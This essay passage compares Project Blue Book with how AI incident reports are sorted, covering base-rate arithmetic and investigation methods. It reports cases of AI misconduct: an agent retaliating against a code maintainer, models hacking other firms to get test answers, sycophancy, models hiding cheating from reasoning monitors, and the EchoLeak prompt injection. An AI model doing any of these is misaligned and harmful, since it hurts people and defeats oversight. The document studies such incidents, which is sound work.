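The team instructed its scoring model to "default to mundane error" when it was unclear whether a post showed scheming or a mundane error, and to choose the lower score when it was unclear which of two applied. Battelle had the opposite rule and labeled cases "unknowns" when disagreements about them remained unresolved.

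Suppose 100 reports arrive. The evaluators agree that 70 are ordinary and that 10 fit no ordinary explanation, but they can't settle the other 20. Battelle's rule includes the unsettled reports, giving 30 unknowns, while the scheming study's rule leaves them out, giving 10 incidents. If a later investigation finds that 8 of the 20 were out of the ordinary, the correct figure is 18, so Battelle's count is 12 too high and the scheming study's is 8 too low.

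The scheming study's rule suits its purpose better than Battelle's would. An "unknown" was only supposed to mean that nothing familiar fitted, while a "scheming-related incident" is a positive claim about what an AI system did, which needs evidence. With 183,420 posts to score, counting doubtful cases as scheming by default could also have left the clear cases far outnumbered.

The rule leaves doubtful cases out of the count. A post with a score of 4 might show an agent doing something very odd in a screenshot that cuts off too early. It is grouped with jokes and advertisements among the roughly 182,500 screened posts that scored below 5. The team has the individual scores, so it could publish the number of 3s and 4s next to the total. Readers would then know how far the count might rise with better evidence.

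The count of 698 is probably far below the true number of such incidents, since most people who see an AI system misbehave don't post about it on X. Still, it isn't a guaranteed minimum, because the rule, though cautious, limits only one kind of error. Convincing fakes, duplicates and mistakes like the one with Antigravity all raise the count, and nobody has measured how many there are.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which also relies on posts on X. Eastern Eye (2026) reported that the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents so far in 2026, most of them from software developers who use AI at work. The OECD's monitor filed the observatory's July cases as a single incident.

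### Where cases without a known cause go

None of these systems has a label that means quite the same as Blue Book's "unidentified".

| System | What it mainly decides | Nearest thing to "cause not found" |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Whether an AI system is implicated, and which reports belong together | An optional classification of known and potential causes |
| OECD monitor | Whether an event is an incident, a hazard or unrelated | Nothing in its published method |
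| MIT tracker | The type of risk and the severity of harm | "Other" as a cause, and a low confidence rating |
| Agent Incident Registry | Who or what acted, how, and whether anyone suffered harm | "Unknown" in individual fields, and a flag for debatable cases |
| METR's catalogue | How far an agent overreached and how much it deceived | No grade for it on either scale |
| Scheming study | How strong the evidence of scheming is | Scores of 3 and 4, which don't count |

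The MIT tracker records whether a human or an AI system was responsible for an incident, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the problem arose before or after the system went into use. Each of these fields also allows the answer "other". An entry can therefore show that an AI system unintentionally caused harm after its release without explaining why it did so, much as a Blue Book record could place an object in the sky without identifying it.

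The Agent Incident Registry has the most careful rules for missing information. When a source doesn't mention something, the registry records it as "unknown", never as absent. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether any safeguard worked, and Kumar and colleagues leave that question out of their analysis. They also flagged 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent, a person or an attacker was responsible. But "unknown" only means that the published sources lacked the answer, which is closer to Blue Book's "insufficient information" than to its "unidentified".

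An incident can be classed as "cause not found" only if somebody has looked for the cause. Blue Book's staff could check flight plans and balloon records, though they did so unevenly. The systems for sorting AI incident reports rely mostly on what other people have published. METR has the transcripts of its own tests, but in most other cases the company that built or ran the AI holds the evidence needed to establish the cause. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of the worst agent incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Until such investigations are routine, nobody can calculate the share of AI incidents that remain unexplained and compare it with Blue Book's 5.6%.

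## When is an AI incident explained, and when is it genuine?

The most serious flaw in the comparison between Project Blue Book and AI incident reporting is that an AI incident can be explained and still be real. If Blue Book could show that a flying saucer was Venus, the case was over, because there had never been a saucer. But when a company traces its chatbot's bad answers to a software bug, the explanation confirms the complaint.

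Blue Book investigated claims about what an object was. If the object was Venus, it wasn't a Soviet bomber, so an ordinary identification ruled out everything the Air Force was looking for. In an AI incident, people usually know that the system was a chatbot or a coding agent, but they disagree about what it did, whether it hurt anyone and why. A bug or a badly chosen training reward may explain why the system did something, but any harm it caused still happened.

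An AI incident is therefore "explained" if its cause is known and "genuine" if the reported conduct or harm occurred, and anyone sorting incidents has to judge the two separately. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among classification schemes for AI incidents, some of which record why an incident happened while others record the harm it did.

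| | Cause known | Cause not settled |
|---|---|---|
| **The reported conduct or harm occurred** | Anthropic's three bugs (2025) | The attack on a matplotlib maintainer (2026) |
| **It didn't occur, or nobody has shown that it did** | The "rogue drone" story (2023) | The viral Moltbook posts (2026) |

The table is an inference from these four cases, not an established scheme. In the bottom row, there may be no event to explain, so "cause" means whatever produced the report.

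### The rogue drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces the Society's summary, in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator sometimes refused permission to strike, so the drone "killed the operator". When its trainers took away points for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to control it.

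After the story went viral, Hamilton told the Society that he "mis-spoke". There had been no simulation, only a "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied on 2 June that any such test took place, according to Air Force Times (2023).

Because the story came from Hamilton's own talk, his retraction is good evidence against it, but not quite proof. Full Fact couldn't verify exactly which simulations the Air Force had run (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*), and The War Zone pointed out that a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida.

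The drone story has two kinds of explanation. The first is that the story was a thought experiment, which explains the *report* and removes the case as completely as identifying Venus would remove a UFO sighting. The second is that the drone attacked its operator to earn points, which explains its *behaviour*. If the test had been real, this second finding would have confirmed the incident and shown the Air Force what to fix. Anyone who marks an AI incident file "explained" should say which kind of explanation they mean.

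### Bad answers with a known cause

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident log, shows that the company had found the root causes by 12 September and closed the case on 17 September. Three bugs had overlapped. According to InfoQ (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Misconfigured servers corrupted some output from three models for four to nine days. A bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, affected a fourth model for almost two weeks.

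Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to any one cause. Someone sorting them by wording alone might reasonably have decided that users were imagining things. The users were right that something had gone wrong, though none of them could have known what.

Anthropic also denied the more serious claim that it had made Claude's answers worse to save computing power. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and that the problems came from "infrastructure bugs alone". By this account, the complaints were genuine in reporting that Claude's answers had got worse, but not in claiming that Anthropic had done this to save computing power. The second finding depends more on the company's word than the first.

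A similar but less clear-cut episode occurred in 2026, when users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, again complained of worse results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes. In one, a deliberate trade-off, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium on 4 March because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the medium setting. The company told users about the change, later called it the wrong trade-off and reversed it on 7 April.

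Anthropic wrote in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be true, because it had changed a default setting, not the model. But a user who claimed that the company had knowingly made the product a little less capable in exchange for speed would have been right. Whether this case is genuine depends on whether the target claim says "model" or "product", so the people sorting it need to write that claim down before they look at the evidence.

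### A real attack with an unsettled cause

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison 2026). This is the case that scored 8 in the scheming study.

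The attack certainly happened, since the post and the agent's activity on the programming site GitHub were public. Its cause is much less clear. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his website, The Shamblog, Shambaugh worked out that the agent had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

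The activity data is good evidence that software was doing the work. It is much weaker evidence of who wanted the attack, because an operator needs only a few seconds to type an instruction. Shambaugh accepted that the data left this open.

The operator then came forward anonymously and said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it was published. They said they usually sent the agent messages like "respond how you want". They also shared the agent's "soul document", a plain text file that it read at the start of each session. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right.

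On The Shamblog, Shambaugh gave his odds for three versions of events:

- 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval
- 20% that the operator directed or approved it
- 5% that a person was posing as an AI agent

Several details support the autonomous version. The research and the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand. The agent's posts used plain apostrophes, while the operator's statement used curly ones, which suggests that the operator wrote it separately in a word processor. But nobody has verified who the operator is, the soul document could be invented, and there are no logs of the agent's activity beyond GitHub. By Battelle's grades, a 75% explanation is "doubtful", which seems about right.

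Even if the agent acted autonomously, part of the cause is unknown. The operator may have written a combative soul document, or the agent may have made it more combative over time, since the file included an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator couldn't say when the line about not standing down had appeared.

Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario matters less than people suppose, because either way personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace. He is right as far as a victim is concerned, or a website deciding whether to remove such a post. But someone trying to prevent the next attack needs to know the cause, because banning abusive operators would do little about an agent that rewrites its own instructions.

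Whether the case is genuine also depends on the claim being tested. It is a genuine case of an AI agent's post harming someone, and probably a genuine case of an agent attacking someone without being told to. It isn't clearly a case of scheming, because scheming has to be covert and the agent published the attack openly and linked to it. The post contained factual errors, but an AI system can make those without intending to deceive anyone.

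### Moltbook and the problem of human authors

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents that seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and plotting against humanity. These posts were alarming because the agents had supposedly come up with them on their own.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, looked into viral screenshots of posts about agents communicating in secret. One of the posts may never have existed, according to Reason (2026). He traced two others to people marketing AI messaging apps, as Fortune (2026) also reported.

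Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour by looking at timing. OpenClaw, the software behind most of the agents, wakes each agent on a schedule. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals and that human prompting would disturb the rhythm. For each author, Li calculated the coefficient of variation,

$$\mathrm{CoV} = \frac{s}{\bar{x}}$$

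where $\bar{x}$ is the average gap between posts and $s$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Li classed authors with a value below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and those above 1 as human-influenced (54.8%).

Li classed 54.8% of authors as human-influenced, but counted only the 9,838 with at least five posts. That excluded the other 82%, so the human-influenced group is about 5,400 of nearly 56,000 authors, or just under 10%. "Human-influenced" can also mean that a person told an agent to post, even if the person didn't write the post. People have turned the 54.8% into a claim that humans posing as bots produced over half of Moltbook's activity, and Shambaugh repeats a version of that claim.

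Irregular timing is weak evidence that a human was involved. The schedule determines when an agent wakes up, but the agent then decides whether to post. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts half the time, at random, has a coefficient of about 0.7 with no human involved. Interruptions can raise the coefficient even more. By the times Li gives, a security breach took Moltbook offline for almost 68 hours (Li calls it 44). An agent that otherwise posted every four hours for two weeks would have a coefficient of about 1.6, and so count as human-influenced, unless the calculation left out the outage.

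Lewis (2026) objects in *Autoreflection* that irregular timing doesn't prove that a human was the author, even though regular timing can prove automation. In *Form Without Function* (2026), for example, 99 of the 100 most active agents still on the site near the end of the study acted at irregular intervals, yet their median gaps were under four minutes. One agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no human typist could do.

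Li's most quoted finding is that no viral phenomenon began with a clearly autonomous agent. But Li could classify the first author's timing for only four of the six phenomena. Since 15.3% of classifiable authors counted as autonomous, four authors picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). Li also treats the return from the outage as a check on the method, but says in one place that human-influenced agents came back first and in another that scheduled agents did.

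So Li hasn't shown that people were behind most of the viral posts, and nobody has shown that agents produced them unprompted. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) uses timing to argue that posting on Moltbook was mostly automated, but an automated post can still carry out a human's wishes. As *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out, people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so a hostile post may not reflect any intention of the agent's own. For now, the viral posts belong in the bottom right box of the table, but better records could move individual posts into any of the other three.

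### Harm without deception, and deception without harm

Existing laws already use different target claims. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European Union's AI Act with California's SB 53. The AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has happened, so an ordinary software fault that kills someone could qualify. SB 53 also covers an advanced model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that secretly disables its monitoring could therefore be reportable in California before it has harmed anyone.

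A known cause doesn't always settle whether a system deceived someone. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan recount in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that the company suspected several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including greater use of user feedback. If OpenAI was right, its explanation also confirms that the flattery was real.

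Suppose a model had gone further and learned to praise work it had correctly judged to be bad. The same reward for pleasing users could explain that behaviour, but it would still be reasonable to call the behaviour deception. A training reward can explain how a model acquired a tendency without showing that the tendency is innocent. Finding a bad reward is therefore a poor reason to close a case about deception, although Venus was an excellent reason to close a case about a bomber. A log showing that the model never opened the work it praised would be a much better reason, since the model would have had no judgement to hide.

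### What an AI investigator can check

Blue Book's evaluators had a witness's account and some records of what else was in the sky, but they couldn't replay the sighting. An AI investigator may have a complete record of what the system received and produced, and may be able to run the system again.

When an AI agent causes harm, Ezell and colleagues suggest looking for three kinds of cause. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as an ambiguous request or a broken tool. *Cognitive errors* occur when the agent misses information, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out its choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable behaviour, without assuming that agents think like people.

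Several of these causes can contribute to the same incident. If a web page contains hidden instructions and an agent obeys them by sending someone's private data to a stranger, the malicious page is a contextual factor, the lack of a filter is a system factor, and the agent's failure to tell the page's instructions from its user's is a cognitive error. All three explanations can be true, whereas a Blue Book sighting normally had one explanation, such as a balloon or an aircraft. An "explained" AI incident may therefore still have other causes that need fixing.

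Each kind of record helps to test a different part of the chain.

| Record | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| The user's request and anything the agent read | Whether the request was unclear, or somebody had planted instructions |
| System prompt | Whether the developer's own instructions encouraged the behaviour |
| Logs from the code around the model | Whether a filter or another component failed |
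| The model's answers, actions and written reasoning | Where the agent first went wrong |
| Change logs | Whether a recent update introduced the problem |
| Tool versions, permissions and errors | Whether a tool failed or gave the agent too much access |
| Model version, settings and random seed | How to recreate the event |

Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. A malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The public record shows the outcome, but not whether Copilot mistook the commands hidden in the email for its user's or recognised that they came from someone else and obeyed anyway. An investigator would need the logs, the model's reasoning and the details of Microsoft's defences to tell which happened.

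### Running it again

AI investigators' biggest advantage over Blue Book is that they can change one thing and keep everything else the same. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the length of answers, after weeks of testing had found no problem. When users complained, its engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for two models, and the engineers withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

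The same method could test for deception. The invented agent from earlier deletes a set of logs and tells its user that they never existed. An investigator could restore the original files and run the same model 200 times with logs that record a mistake by the agent, then 200 times with logs that contain nothing embarrassing. If the agent deletes the logs in 60 runs of the first kind and 58 of the second, it has probably misread an instruction to tidy up. If the figures are 60 and 3, the contents of the logs affect whether the agent deletes them, and concealment becomes a serious possibility. The investigator could then tell the agent that its user has a backup and see whether it still denies that the logs existed.

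Blue Book investigators could not repeat a sighting under different conditions, such as Venus without the clouds, so they could only rule out ordinary explanations. Some AI incidents can be rerun with the conditions changed, and this can produce positive evidence for the worrying explanation.

### Where the evidence runs out

AI systems usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. If a failure happens in 1% of runs, an investigator who tries 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 300 runs. Failing to reproduce a reported failure is weak evidence that the report was wrong, unless the investigator has made enough attempts under the right conditions.

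Those conditions can be hard to find. One of the bugs behind the 2026 complaints affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, after which Claude Code discarded its earlier reasoning on every turn and seemed forgetful. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the complaints at first through its own use of the product or its tests, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug, and engineers needed over a week to confirm the cause. Users' reports were essential. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

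A rerun can also mislead if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe experiments in which cues that a scenario was a test changed how models behaved, so good behavior in a reconstruction doesn't necessarily clear an agent that lies in ordinary use.

Investigators sometimes can't rerun an incident because the developer has retired the model, and a newer version may not share the fault. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so an investigator would first have to establish which one wrote the attack. They would also need the soul document as it stood that day, with a history of who had changed it. With the model and the document, they could remove the line about not standing down and see whether the agent still retaliated.

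Logs disappear too. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing. A report that arrives two months late may therefore have to go under "insufficient information", however serious the alleged conduct. (Whether outsiders can see the logs that do survive is a separate problem.)

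The reasoning that many models write out before they act is tempting evidence, but it doesn't always reflect the process that produced the answer. It can be revealing, as when OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on a test before doing it. However, Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising models for writing about cheating led them to hide it. A written plan to deceive is a strong lead, which an investigator should check against the agent's actions and, if possible, with a controlled change. If a developer penalised a model for suspicious thoughts, their absence from its reasoning is very weak evidence of innocence.

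## What do unexplained cases prove, and how do base rates change the answer?

An unexplained case is some evidence for the target claim, but usually much less than it seems. Its weight depends on the base rate (the share of incoming reports that are genuine) and on how often ordinary cases go unexplained. People argued for decades about Blue Book's unidentified sightings without knowing either number.

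### The argument over the residue

On 27 December 1969, ten days after the Air Force announced the end of Blue Book, Hynek (1969), the project's former astronomer, explained to a scientific symposium why the unexplained cases had changed his mind. He had thought for years that UFO reports were a craze built on hoaxes and mistakes, but he reasoned that a craze should have died out, and this one hadn't. He still believed that the great majority of reports were mistakes, and he was interested only in those that trained investigators had tried and failed to explain.

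Sceptics usually replied that the unexplained cases were simply the worst mistakes. If thousands of people look at planets and aircraft, a few will describe them so badly that nobody can recognise them. Hynek had once firmly agreed, but by 1969 he thought this argument assumed that all the reports were of one kind. Someone who measures the fruit on the ground in an apple orchard will find a few very large apples. If watermelons are lying among them and the measurer doesn't notice the difference, they will be recorded as very large apples too.

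To find the important reports among those left unexplained, Hynek scored each one on two scales and plotted the scores on a diagram. "Strangeness" was the number of details that needed explaining and how hard they were to explain. "Probability" was the chance that the event had happened more or less as described, which he judged from things like the witnesses' eyesight, training and reputation. A case with a single witness could get no more than a quarter of the marks for probability. The important reports scored high on both scales, and Hynek admitted that this part of the diagram was "not heavily populated".

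The probability score is the weak part of this scheme. Sane and honest people reported seeing windows on the burning debris of Zond IV, so a witness's good reputation does little to rule out that kind of error.

Hynek had a stronger argument when he criticised how the Air Force closed cases. In 1957 two control tower operators in Albuquerque, with 23 years' combined experience, watched something like a lighted, upended car for about six minutes. Radar tracked it for part of that time. The investigating officer found both men "completely competent and reliable", and Blue Book identified the object as an aircraft. According to Hynek, the reasoning was that the witnesses were sound and the object matched nothing else, so it had to be an aircraft. An office that reasons this way will explain away a genuine anomaly as easily as an ordinary sighting.

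The atmospheric physicist James McDonald told Congress in 1968 that it would be "rash indeed" to put thousands of UFO reports down to confabulation. Hartmann replied for Condon's committee that if the great majority of reports are mistakes, their number proves nothing, and only the few unexplained cases matter. He thought some unexplained cases were inevitable because the ordinary things that can look strange are "effectively infinite" in variety, so no investigator can list them all in advance.

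While working on the Colorado study, Hartmann himself looked out of an airliner's window and saw a grey disc drifting past below the horizon. He was shaken enough to start taking notes. Then he saw a second aircraft in the distance, and when his own pilot banked, it came to look like a grey disc too. He had been looking through the exhaust of the jet engine under the wing. If the pilot hadn't banked, Hartmann would have added his own report to the unexplained cases, despite being a trained UFO investigator.

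The other side could also cite the Colorado study, which by Hynek's count left about a quarter of its cases unexplained. Its staff wrote that a "mechanical device of unknown origin" was the most probable explanation for one case from Lakenheath in England, which involved both radar and visual sightings, though they couldn't entirely rule out more conventional explanations.

Later sceptics have mostly repeated Hartmann's point in a more general form. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, writes in Scientific American's *UFOs, UAPs and CRAPs* that every field of science has anomalies its main theory can't explain, and that this doesn't make the theory wrong. That's true, but it doesn't help us decide when anomalies should make us doubt the theory.

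In *Modeling the 'Unknown' Label*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests a way to test whether unexplained reports include something new. People trying to read blurred letters of the alphabet, for example, might label an image "unknown" because the blur has made it unlike any letter, because it is halfway between two letters, or because it is a character from another alphabet. Only the third cause involves a new type of character. Hanson proposes fitting a statistical model to all the reports, including the explained ones, to see whether the first two causes can account for the unknowns or whether some of them cluster around a new type.

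Battelle's study contained something like each of these. Battelle classed the halfway cases as "unknown" under its rule for unresolved disagreements, and its attempt to draw a typical flying saucer was an informal search for a new cluster. The search failed, which is weak evidence against Hynek's watermelons. Hanson warns that his method would need good descriptions of the reports' features, and Battelle's punched cards didn't even record manoeuvres.

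### A ceiling of 2%

Hartmann also estimated how many real craft could have crossed American skies without leaving better evidence. He started with spectacular fireballs and Zond IV, for which he knew roughly how many people lived under the object's path and how long it was visible. Multiplying the two gives the exposure in person-seconds. He estimated that about 6 million person-seconds produced one report, so a fireball visible for ten seconds above a city of 600,000 would produce about one.

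Hartmann then supposed that 2% of UFO reports were real. That would be about 900 reports over 20 years, or around 5.4 billion person-seconds of exposure. He made similar estimates from the number of witnesses and the number of photographs. The three results differed by a factor of 100, but his representative figure meant that every person in the United States had once had a real UFO above the horizon for about 40 seconds. Hartmann thought it would "border on the incredible" for so much traffic to leave so little hard evidence, and he put the share of truly extraordinary cases at between 0 and 2%.

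The 2% is a judgement about what is believable, not a statistical limit. The fireball figures also suit bright, distant objects better than the close encounters that interested Hynek most. Someone who thinks a craft has chased their car is much more likely to notice and report it than someone who lives under a fireball's path, so it would take far less exposure to produce the same number of reports. The 2% ceiling is also fairly loose, since it would allow about 250 extraordinary cases among Blue Book's 12,618, more than a third of the 701 it left unidentified.

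### Stones from the sky

People who think scientists dismiss UFO witnesses too quickly often point to meteorites. The French Academy of Sciences formally rejected claims in 1772 that three stones had fallen from the sky, and scientists did not generally accept that stones fall from the sky until after 1803. The sociologist Ron Westrum examined how reports of these falls reached scientists, or failed to, in *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies*.

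In 1759 John Pringle, a future president of the Royal Society in London, argued that meteors never reached the ground. He wrote that if they did, there would have been conclusive evidence long ago. About 40 years earlier, the society's journal had printed an account of a meteor striking the earth in Jamaica. Westrum calls Pringle's mistake the "fallacy of complete reporting", the assumption that if something had happened, the experts would have heard about it.

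An Italian scholar named Tata could have told Pringle otherwise. In the 1750s a young prince told him that a stone had fallen from the air in Calabria, and Tata had trouble not laughing. The prince then sent him the stone with a sworn statement from the witnesses. Tata was impressed, but his friends warned him that other scholars would attack him or treat him with polite disbelief. According to Westrum, Tata waited 39 years to publish, until after another fall near Siena in 1794.

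Scholars thought falling stones were impossible, so they ridiculed reports of them. The ridicule discouraged people from reporting, and the lack of good reports then seemed to confirm that no stones fell.

Several things broke the circle. Chemists found that stones from different places had a similar composition, and Westrum notes that this gave scientists a way to tell true meteorites from false ones without relying entirely on witnesses. Two respected scientists, Laplace and Biot, suggested that the stones came from volcanoes on the Moon. They were wrong, but their theory gave many of their colleagues an explanation they could take seriously. A fall at L'Aigle in France then persuaded even some of the most reluctant scientists.

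Westrum is careful about the limits of the comparison with UFOs. Many of the "thunderstones" that people had collected were not meteorites, so the scholars' distrust was often justified. The example is also subject to selection bias. Meteorites are famous because the witnesses turned out to be right, and hardly anyone remembers the reported marvels that were never confirmed. The case therefore shows that scientists can wrongly ignore witnesses, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

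Tata also had a stone he could give a chemist to analyze. UFO witnesses had nothing comparable, which is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. But Hynek would have answered that he had spent years asking the Air Force for teams that could reach a sighting immediately.

Hynek had evidence that many witnesses didn't report what they saw. When he asked audiences whether they or a close friend had had a puzzling UFO experience, more than 10% usually raised a hand, but virtually nobody did when he asked who had reported it officially. He guessed that dozens of sightings went unreported for each one that reached the authorities.

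If the unreported sightings are the same mixture of Venus and aircraft as the reported ones, including them adds cases without making any one of them more likely to be genuine. Including them would matter if people were especially reluctant to report the strangest experiences, as Tata was. But the Zond IV witnesses who thought they had seen something extraordinary were the most eager to write in, so the bias can go either way.

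### The arithmetic

The argument becomes clearer with three numbers:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of all reports that are genuine.
- *g* is the chance that a genuine case ends up unexplained.
- *m* is the chance that a mundane, or ordinary, case ends up unexplained.

(For this purpose a case is genuine if it really is an instance of the target claim, whether or not anybody ever manages to show it.)

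The residue is the share of all cases left unexplained. It consists of the genuine cases that nobody explained and the ordinary cases that nobody explained:

$$\text{residue} = pg + (1-p)m$$

The chance that any one unexplained case is genuine is the first part divided by the whole:

$$P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{unexplained}) = \frac{pg}{pg + (1-p)m}$$

Suppose investigators fail to explain 90% of genuine cases and 5.5% of ordinary ones. Both figures are invented, though the second is close to the share of reports that Blue Book officially left unexplained. The table applies them to a million reports at two base rates of genuine cases.

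| | 1 in 10,000 reports is genuine | 5% of reports are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reports | 100 | 50,000 |
| Genuine and unexplained | 90 | 45,000 |
| Ordinary and unexplained | 54,995 | 52,250 |
| Chance that an unexplained case is genuine | 0.16% | 46% |

The investigators are equally good in both columns, and an unexplained case could look the same in each. But in the first column it is almost certainly a mistake that nobody has worked out yet, while in the second the chance of that is close to 50%.

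The same calculation can be done with odds. Failing to explain a case multiplies the odds that it is genuine by *g*/*m*, which is about 16 here. Hynek was therefore right that resisting explanation counts as evidence, although, as the sceptics held, it can be far from enough to show that a case is genuine. It counts in favour only if *g* is larger than *m*. If an office reasons as Blue Book did about the Albuquerque object, and explains away genuine cases as readily as ordinary ones, *g* equals *m* and an unexplained case is no evidence either way.

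No one can work out the base rate from the size of the residue without knowing *g* and *m*. If *g* is 90%, Blue Book's residue of 5.6% fits each of the following situations exactly.

| Base rate | Share of ordinary cases that go unexplained | Chance that an unexplained case is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 0 |
| 1% | 4.7% | 16% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 81% |

The 701 cases fit the top and bottom rows equally well. A believer can pick the bottom row by assuming that the investigators were very good at recognising ordinary things, and a sceptic can pick the top row by assuming that they were a little worse.

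McDonald's appeal to sheer numbers has a subtler flaw. A large number of unidentified cases supports his argument only if the base rate isn't tiny, which is what people were arguing about. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one of Blue Book's unidentified cases was genuine, even though each would be 99.8% likely to be ordinary. With a base rate of one in a million, that chance would fall to about 1%.

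Hynek made a similar argument about photographs. If 25 separate pictures each survived exhaustive tests, he said, the probability that all 25 were hoaxes would be extremely small. If each had an independent 50% chance of being a hoax, that probability would be about 1 in 34 million. But the 25 would be what remained of a much larger number of photographs after testing, and the same trick can pass the tests more than once.

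### No confirmed case in 12,618

Blue Book never confirmed an extraordinary case, and this puts some limit on the base rate. If every report has the same chance *p* of being genuine, the chance of seeing none in 12,618 is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 12,618 times. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, set that chance to 5% and solve:

$$(1-p)^{12{,}618} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.024\%$$

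With 95% confidence, then, no more than about 1 report in 4,200 was genuine. This limit is much tighter than Hartmann's 2%, but it depends on two assumptions that may not hold.

One assumption is that the Air Force would have recognised every genuine case. The worked example contradicts this, because if 90% of genuine cases end up unexplained, investigators can confirm at most 10% of them. The limit then rises tenfold, to about 1 report in 420. Blue Book had no label for a genuine case, and if investigators could never have confirmed one, there is no limit.

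The other assumption is that the reports were independent. Sightings came in waves, and the same few people judged them with the same methods, so an error that made them miss one genuine case would probably have made them miss others. If the 12,618 cases provided only as much information as 3,000 independent ones, the limit would be 0.1% even if the office recognized every genuine case it received.

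The physicist R. V. Jones, whom Hartmann quotes, made an argument that relies less on the evaluators. If so many saucers had really visited, one should by now have broken down or left some trace, and a crashed machine would be evidence even without a good witness or careful sorting of reports. This is a better reason than the 12,618 closed files to think the base rate for alien craft was very low, though it applies much less to rare natural phenomena, which might leave nothing behind.

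### A base rate above zero

There are confirmed cases involving AI systems, so nobody has to argue from missing evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that news emerged in July 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal testing and hacked companies. According to Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the OpenAI system was taking a cybersecurity test and hacked into another firm's server to get the answers. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its systems had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, and Meta said that one of its agents had exploited a weakness in another company's service.

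So *p* is certainly above zero for the claim that AI agents sometimes break into places they have no permission to enter. The July cases don't establish the rate of scheming, which also requires the system to hide what it is doing.

The rate also differs greatly between channels. Only about 1 in 200 of the screened posts in the scheming study scored high enough to count, while every entry in METR's catalogue is a clear case because METR selected only clear cases. Suppose that 0.5% of tips from social media are genuine, as are 20% (an invented figure) of reports from a company's security team, which has already weeded out the obvious errors. With the same *g* and *m* as before, an unexplained tip has about an 8% chance of being genuine, and an unexplained report from the security team about 80%. An organisation that applies one rule to both will either believe too many of the tips or dismiss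 too many of the security team's reports.

Base rates for AI can also change within months. In the scheming study, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the month from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the month to 12 March 2026, a 4.9-fold rise. The number of screened reports rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

Most of the increase came late. The totals leave 314 incidents for the 88 days in between, so the daily rate rose from 2.0 to about 3.6 and then to 10.0. During those months companies released several new models for agents, and OpenClaw appeared in November.

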